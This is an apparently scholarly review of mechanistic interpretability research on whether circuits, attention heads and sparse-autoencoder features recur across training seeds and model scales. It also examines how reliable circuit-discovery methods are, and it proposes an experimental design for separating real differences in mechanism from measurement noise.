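Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, instead counted how many components carry the information that determines an answer.

They first trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track parity (1 if the number of ones so far is odd, 0 if it is even). To test a group of units, they ran a network on one beginning, such as 100, and separately on a "donor" beginning, such as 110. They copied the group's activity from the donor run into the first run, then continued the first run with an ending, such as 100. The full sequence 100100 has parity 0, while 110100 has parity 1, so if the network outputs 1, the copied units carried the donor's parity.

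The circuit's size is the smallest number of units for which this succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. All 30 networks solved the task perfectly. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

He and colleagues applied the same test to attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. They used indirect-object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead, so its correct answer is "John". They copied the heads' outputs only at the last token, so the test identifies the heads that produce the answer there but not the earlier parts of the circuit.

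At a 90% threshold, each of the five seed models needed exactly two heads, and in each model only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. At 95%, some seed models needed two heads and others needed three, although all were at least 98.9% accurate on the task. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads at 90%, but it was trained with a different recipe, so the seed alone cannot explain that difference.

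The counts depend on the threshold because they turn a continuous success rate into a whole number. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, and both models have a group of three that succeeds 97% of the time. At a threshold of 95%, the first model needs two heads and the second needs three, even though their best pairs differ by only 0.2 percentage points. At 90%, both need two.

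The number of heads needed can also change within a single training run. Over the second half of one model's training, the number needed at 95% went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Comparing two seeds at their last checkpoint could therefore show a difference that would disappear with slightly more training.

A reliable difference in the number of attention heads involved does not necessarily mean that two models use different algorithms. Three heads in one model may together do what two do in another, just as neurons in small networks can share a feature in different proportions.

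### What it costs to be sure

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. He and colleagues calculated how many interventions this comparison needs to have a guaranteed error rate.

Take the claim that some pair of heads succeeds more than 95% of the time. If the best pair's true success rate is p and the threshold is τ, each test of that pair provides on average this much information against the possibility that the claim is false:

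D = p·ln(p/τ) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

No procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim can do so with fewer than ln(1/α)/D interventions on average, where α is the allowed probability of confirming a false one. With α at 5%, the formula gives these minimum values:

| True success rate of the best pair | Distance from the 95% threshold | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
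| 98% | 3 points | about 250 |
| 96% | 1 point | about 2,700 |
| 95.1% | 0.1 points | about 280,000 |

Near the threshold, D is proportional to the square of the distance, so a test at one-tenth the distance needs about a hundred times as many interventions. The tests that He and colleagues ran needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

Checking the claim directly on a batch of prompts takes less work but is less reliable. In one test, the claim was false because the threshold was set half a percentage point above the best group's true rate, yet it still appeared true 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

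Showing that two heads are enough takes only one successful pair, but showing that two is the minimum requires ruling out every head on its own. Showing that three is the minimum requires ruling out every pair as well. In tests on seven larger language models, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

He and colleagues could still certify the exact number of attention heads needed in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. The result shows that similarly accurate models can need different numbers of heads, but because these models differ in size as well as seed, it doesn't show that the seed caused the difference.

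### What develops on schedule

The timing of some simple mechanisms varies much less between seeds than the number of heads involved. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The study used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order.

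At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model sentences from a set of English stories and recorded the strongest previous-token attention of any head. This attention began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

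All the curves start low and rise once, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Most of the 16 checkpoints come at or before step 1,000, so they give more detail about when the rise begins than about its later course. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test how the heads affect the predictions.

The heads' positions varied more. Across seeds of the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 or layer 4.

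Van der Wal and colleagues found similar regularity in broader measurements of these models. Information about grammar and meaning became easier to read from the models' internal activity at similar times across seeds. The researchers also used statistics of the weights to group checkpoints into five successive states. In the models with 160 million parameters, the first change of state came at about step 2,000 for every seed. Its timing varied more in the largest models, with a standard deviation of about 23,000 steps even after excluding two outlier runs.

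Those two runs, both at the largest size, were the only clear outliers in accuracy among the 50. Their training loss spiked, and the statistics of their weights departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. An interpretability researcher who chose one of them would be studying an unusual model, even though its design and training recipe were the same as the others'.

Models trained from different seeds can also disagree on individual questions even when average accuracy is stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two multiple-choice science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions and differ on more than a third, even if their scores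 are nearly equal. Agreement was highest early in training, at about 0.7, perhaps because the models all favoured the same wrong answers before they had learned much.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes and training checkpoints rather than seeds. They traced the circuits for four tasks, including indirect-object identification, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Several kinds of attention head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

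Individual heads then changed roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head stopped helping the model continue sequences such as days of the week as a head in the last layer started to do so. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm also persisted. In the circuit for indirect-object identification, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this signal to steer attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining one. The researchers measured how much of the performance depended on each step and found no dramatic shifts once the circuit had formed. The same steps appeared in larger models, with small differences. For instance, the smallest model compared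 had no heads dedicated to detecting duplicate tokens, while the others did.

If one attention head can take over another's role within one training run while the algorithm stays the same, then finding that role in different heads across two seeds is weak evidence that the models learned different algorithms. Tigges and colleagues caution, though, that they studied simple tasks and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

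### Skills that only some seeds learn

In other cases, the seed determines whether a model learns a skill at all, or which of two rules it learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size, and each seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data.

At many model sizes, the results formed two groups: some models extended addition to longer numbers, and the others largely failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump in ability, even though the probability of success had risen gradually. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so a threshold alone did not create the split, as it can when counting attention heads.

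A grammar task gives clearer evidence about the mechanism. The models had to turn statements into questions, for example by changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit all the training questions. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary.

The rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which is correct English. The first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

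Zhao and colleagues trained models from 80 random seeds in each setting. When the training text mostly favoured the main-clause rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the other rule. The smaller three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently.

The split resembles the one between composing and copying in the transformers trained on arithmetic anchors, but here the initialization scale is fixed and only the seed varies. The two groups of models give different answers to unfamiliar sentences, so they differ in more than which heads handle which features.

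Zhao and colleagues also tested pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They redrew the starting weights of only the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further. Across 80 redraws, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the training mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the required format, while the other scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time. This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, but it concerns relearning a lost skill, not pretraining from scratch.

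Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same kind of variation in ordinary Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten seeds learned to do this at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned it at widely varying times, with larger ones learning earlier on average. The researchers attribute this variation to initialization, but the order of the training data also differs between seeds in these models.

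The researchers traced the sudden improvement to attention. For each model, they took the last checkpoint that failed the test and the first that passed it. They ran the earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns of up to 16 heads copied from the later one. This recovered most of the improvement without changing any weights. The useful heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the token to copy, and the model needed both.

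This differs from the regular timing that Trott found for previous-token heads, but the two studies measured different things. Trott measured the strongest such head on ordinary sentences. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model's top prediction became correct on a single prompt, which requires several heads to work together. A common component can develop at the usual time even if a skill that combines it with others develops late or not at all. The exact times that Baherwani and colleagues recorded also shifted slightly when they used more than one prompt.

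### What to expect from the next seed

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small Pythia model track noun phrases. This finding could generalize to another model in several ways. The other model might have heads that perform the same function, develop at the same time, sit at the same depth or connect to other components in the same way. The heads might also occupy a similar region of weight space, which is the least explored of these possibilities.

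The evidence supports some of these claims more than others:

| Part of the finding | What to expect with another seed |
|---|---|
| Function | Common kinds of head usually recur, but a small model may lack a whole skill or learn a different rule |
| Timing | Simple attention patterns begin at similar steps, while skills that combine several heads vary more |
| Depth | Usually the same layer or a neighbouring one, with the weakest matches in the middle layers |
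| Connections | The main steps of one circuit recur across model sizes, which suggests that they may also recur across seeds |
| Head numbers | No reason for them to recur |
| Number of heads | Can differ, especially when a group's success rate is close to the threshold |

It is unclear how these patterns change in much larger models. The Pythia seeds stop at 410 million parameters, and the GPT-2 seeds have about 124 million. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model by Madaan and colleagues (2024), but the intermediate checkpoints were not public. Among the models studied so far, larger ones acquire skills more reliably, but deeper ones have middle-layer heads that are harder to match across seeds. It could therefore be easier to predict which skills a larger model will learn, but harder to predict which heads will implement them.

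## Separating a change of mechanism from a change of measurement

Every comparison between refits relies on a tool that summarizes what happens inside a network. These tools have settings, prompts and sometimes random starting weights of their own, and changing any of these can change the summary even when the network stays the same. If it does, a difference of the same size between networks trained from two seeds is not evidence that they work differently.

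### Dictionaries that depend on their own seed

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features that span many neurons. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild the language model's activity at one layer from a dictionary of directions:

activity ≈ constant + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is the strength of one feature on the current token. The dictionary is large, but only a few features can be active at once. In the TopK version, the autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. The language model stays the same.

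In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and changed only the seed for their starting weights. The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the directions d and once using the weights that switch each feature on. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

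In Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features passed this test, compared with 42% of about 33,000 in Pythia 160M. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a sensible label doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

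The overlap depends on the autoencoder's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. Given one stable and one unstable feature, six statistics from a single run would be enough to identify the stable one about 87% of the time.

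A feature can lack a counterpart in another dictionary even when that dictionary captures the same information. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another covers it with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between any feature of the first and any feature of the second is 0.67, so none of them count as shared, yet both sets span the same space.

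*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. The features that rarely reappeared occupied a lower-dimensional region than the stable ones, and that region was similar from seed to seed. These features also mattered less to the reconstruction, which hardly changed even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features to allow for their lower activity. Counting shared features can therefore make two dictionaries look more different than they are.

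Good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to the reference after 25 million tokens. But on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually match if training finds the best possible dictionary, that dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features, and certain other conditions hold. In the three-dimensional example, the best dictionary is not unique in this sense. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the mismatch to training not finding the best dictionary, since the loss has many local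 optima.

### Scores for connections

Circuit discovery usually starts with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that have different correct answers. For example, "The book on the table" needs a singular verb next, while "The books on the table" needs a plural one. To measure the importance of one connection, or edge, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give that edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output. They average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

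Measuring an edge's effect exactly takes two runs of the model per prompt. The graph of Pythia 160M has about 11,500 edges, so a thousand prompts would take about 23 million runs. Edge attribution patching instead estimates each effect linearly, as the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's value times the change in that value. Scoring every edge on a prompt then takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

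The estimate can be wrong. Suppose an edge has the value z = 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output depends on it as ReLU(z − 1). The true effect is 1, because the output falls from 1 to 0. The gradient on the clean prompt is 1 and the change in value is 2, so the estimate is 2. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over steps between the two prompts. If z moves in equal steps from 2 to 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the true effect.

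In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 25 edges each that share 18 have an index of about 0.56.

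The average index was the same when they redrew the prompts at random from the same set, with repeats allowed. It was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. The circuits from redrawn prompts also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, which means many of them were poor descriptions of the model as well as unstable.

The method's settings mattered more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about choosing a later year, changing how the method combined scores and which replacement values it used gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges, for an index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

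Some of the variation in edge scores is real, since it remains when the scores are computed exactly. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically varied across prompts by about half its average, while with the linear estimate the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging over more prompts helps, but edges close to the cutoff can still move in and out of the circuit.

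Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace the variation to three sources, one of which is the scoring rule. EAP-IG gives every step between the prompts equal weight, even steps where the edge's value hardly changes. If z in the example above stays below 1 for the first 70% of the way, EAP-IG gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the value changes and still gives 1. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

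Better scoring does not remove the effect of prompt wording. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach. Méloux and colleagues' paraphrasing result suggests that circuits depend less on wording, perhaps because they averaged over many prompts before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt.

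The remaining source is mostly an artifact of the measure. Unfaithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's error, is the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's effect, divided by the model's effect. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, unfaithfulness is 4. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, unfaithfulness is only 0.25, although the gap is five times as large.

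### Many circuits for one mechanism, and one circuit for several

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition.

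The circuits for different bands had different edges, but edges found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between runs with rare and common tokens also worked. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the apparent difference in how the models process rare and common words.

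The extraction method removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. If two edges can do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, but the second becomes essential once the first is gone. A small difference in the prompts can then determine which edge is kept. Repeated extractions within the same band also differed from one another.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The word-frequency result still does not rule out specialization at a finer level, such as in features inside a component.

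Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem. They ran circuit discovery on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In the table, a score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the effect of the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

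| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, while the mixed circuit works on both. Only 2% of the mixed circuit's edges were in neither single-task circuit, so it is largely a combination of the two. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have found an accurate circuit and might have described it as one mechanism.

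Rai and colleagues then varied the complexity, syntax or subject matter of prompts within a task and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs, neither did. To address this, they group prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits, and hypothesize that each group has a separate mechanism.

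These findings are compatible, because changing how common the words are is a smaller change than rewriting the sentence. Both studies also show that shared edges are a poor guide. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits worked in both directions and 0.45 when neither worked. Coarser comparisons can be steadier. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that in a task about choosing proof steps, edge overlap sometimes fell to chance while the set of selected attention heads stayed stable.

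### When several explanations pass every test

More data and better estimates would not solve the problem if several explanations fit a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this can happen in a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively.

They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. On average, each circuit's activity was consistent with about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logic gates. They also chose two algorithms in advance and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, where swapping the activity between inputs changed the output exactly as it would if the network were running that algorithm.

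The first neuron of the ones-counter, ReLU(p + q), can be read in two ways. Its values on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, so we have to read the first as OR to explain this network's output. A larger network has more neurons that could supply a step missing from a given reading, so more readings remain possible.

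Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several logic gates at once reduced that number. It is unknown whether similar numbers hold for language models. Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the network. But uniqueness matters for comparing seeds, because two researchers could describe the same network with different algorithms. Finding different algorithms in two networks therefore does not prove that the networks differ.

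### Tests of sameness

A fair comparison first undoes the symmetries by matching units between the networks and allowing for rescaling. This removes differences in how features are allocated to units. It does not help when the same features point in rotated directions, as in the three-dimensional example, so the analysis should also compare the spaces that groups of features span.

Swapping activity between networks is a stronger test because it is causal. If two networks use the same intermediate result, activity from one should work when inserted into the other. Networks trained from different seeds have coordinates that do not correspond, so the swap needs a translation between them. Researchers can fit this translation on some inputs and test it on others.

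However, a flexible translation can compute the answer itself. The ones-counter's hidden activity is (h₁, h₂), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose we translate this activity into (h₁ − 2h₂, 0) and insert it into the difference network, which adds its two neurons. The result is right on all four inputs, although the networks use different algorithms, because the translation has already computed the answer. A convincing swap therefore has to change an intermediate result, such as the parity after three symbols, and lead to the right answer on a continuation that the translation had no access to.

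Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without having to name the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then compare a network's activity with that of its own variant and that of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share a mechanism, the other network should be the closer match about half the time.

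Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant was closer in n rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over ten rounds, s = 20 gives 0, s = 13 gives 0.7 and s = 10 gives 1. The variants show how much activity can change while the mechanism stays the same, which comparing activity alone does not show.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on 100 variants of each of six handwritten algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the two based on counting. On indirect-object identification, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, though the families also differ in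 training data and design.

The method has the same problems as circuit discovery, because if a circuit omits an important component, the resulting variants do change the mechanism. Refits of one model would be a cleaner test than two model families, as would networks that use Clock and Pizza. Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are separate mechanisms.

### A design that separates the sources

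An experiment on initialization can measure each source of variation in turn:

1. **One network.** Repeat the whole analysis with new prompts, new wording, other reasonable settings and, for sparse autoencoders, new seeds.
2. **Several seeds.** Train networks from different random weights of the same scale, with the same examples in the same order, and run the same set of analyses on each.
3. **Several scales.** Multiply each of those random draws by a few constants and train again with the same data order, weight decay and learning rate.
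4. **Held-out inputs.** Before training, choose inputs on which the candidate mechanisms give different answers, and test every network on them.

Multiplying the same random draws by each scale ensures that a difference between scales cannot come from an unlucky draw. Fixing the data order avoids the ambiguity of the additional Pythia seeds, and another set of runs could vary only the order. The comparison should also cover several checkpoints and match networks by loss as well as training time, because a network with a small initialization can learn more slowly.

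Repeated analyses of one network give a baseline for comparing networks trained from different seeds. If two analyses of the same network have an average overlap of 0.80 and analyses of different seeds have 0.78, there is no sign that the seeds differ. If the second figure is 0.45, something in the networks has changed, and the tests of sameness can help identify what. The sample size is the number of networks, so analysing ten networks five times each gives ten independent cases, not fifty.

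| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Repeats on one network differ as much as different seeds do | The tool is too noisy to support a claim about seeds |
| Seeds differ, but not after relabelling | The seed affects allocation |
| Seeds differ after relabelling, but swaps work and held-out answers agree | The networks probably use interchangeable parts or equivalent features |
| Seeds agree at each scale, but swaps fail between scales and held-out answers differ | The scale changes the mechanism under this training recipe |
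| Seeds form two groups, and the size of the groups changes with scale | The scale changes the odds of each mechanism, and the draw decides the individual case |
| Scales differ at first but agree after further training | The scale affects the path |
| Internal comparisons agree, but held-out answers differ | The comparison missed a difference |

On held-out inputs, a consistent switch from one rule's answers to the other's is stronger evidence of a change in mechanism than scattered errors are. Agreement is weaker evidence that the mechanism stayed the same than disagreement is that it changed.

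Detecting the two-group pattern requires many seeds. If a fifth of initializations lead to a second mechanism, the chance of missing it is 33% with five seeds, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. Averaging over seeds would also hide the pattern.

### A guarantee for the analysis only

Researchers can make the analysis of a single network more reliable by repeating it on many random subsets of the prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Circuits*, with a procedure that works with any circuit discovery method. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, reject it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided.

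The vote is then stable under up to r additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where r is the largest whole number with pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ and p is the probability of leaving out each prompt. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Five given prompts are all absent from a subset with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so changing them can affect at most 41% of the subsets. A component with more than 95% of the vote would therefore keep more than half.

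On GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at the same or better accuracy. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the set of prompts, for one fixed network and one discovery method, so a certified circuit could still be absent from a network trained from a different seed.

### Cost and missing models

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI has to study the training process as well as the finished models. They note that most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and that averaging over seeds is a choice to treat each seed's details as noise. That choice is reasonable for a claim about language models in general, but it would discard the evidence needed here.

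Intervening in training can test an explanation more directly than comparing finished models. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Biderman and colleagues, changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability. Researchers studying initialization could likewise change when a suspected component forms and check whether the timing of the behaviour changes too.

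The compute required is a serious obstacle. The extraction pipeline of Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit. At that rate, an experiment with three scales, ten seeds and three repeats would need about 900 GPU-hours to extract 90 circuits, plus the time to train 30 networks. For large language models, training would take most of the compute.

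Public models could save each research group from training its own, but few suites include several seeds, and no public suite of language models seems to vary the initialization scale with the data order fixed. A useful release would include the starting weights, the exact data order and intermediate checkpoints.

Until then, researchers can first test every network on held-out questions, which takes little work, and group the networks by their answers. They can then do the more laborious circuit analysis on at least two networks from each group.
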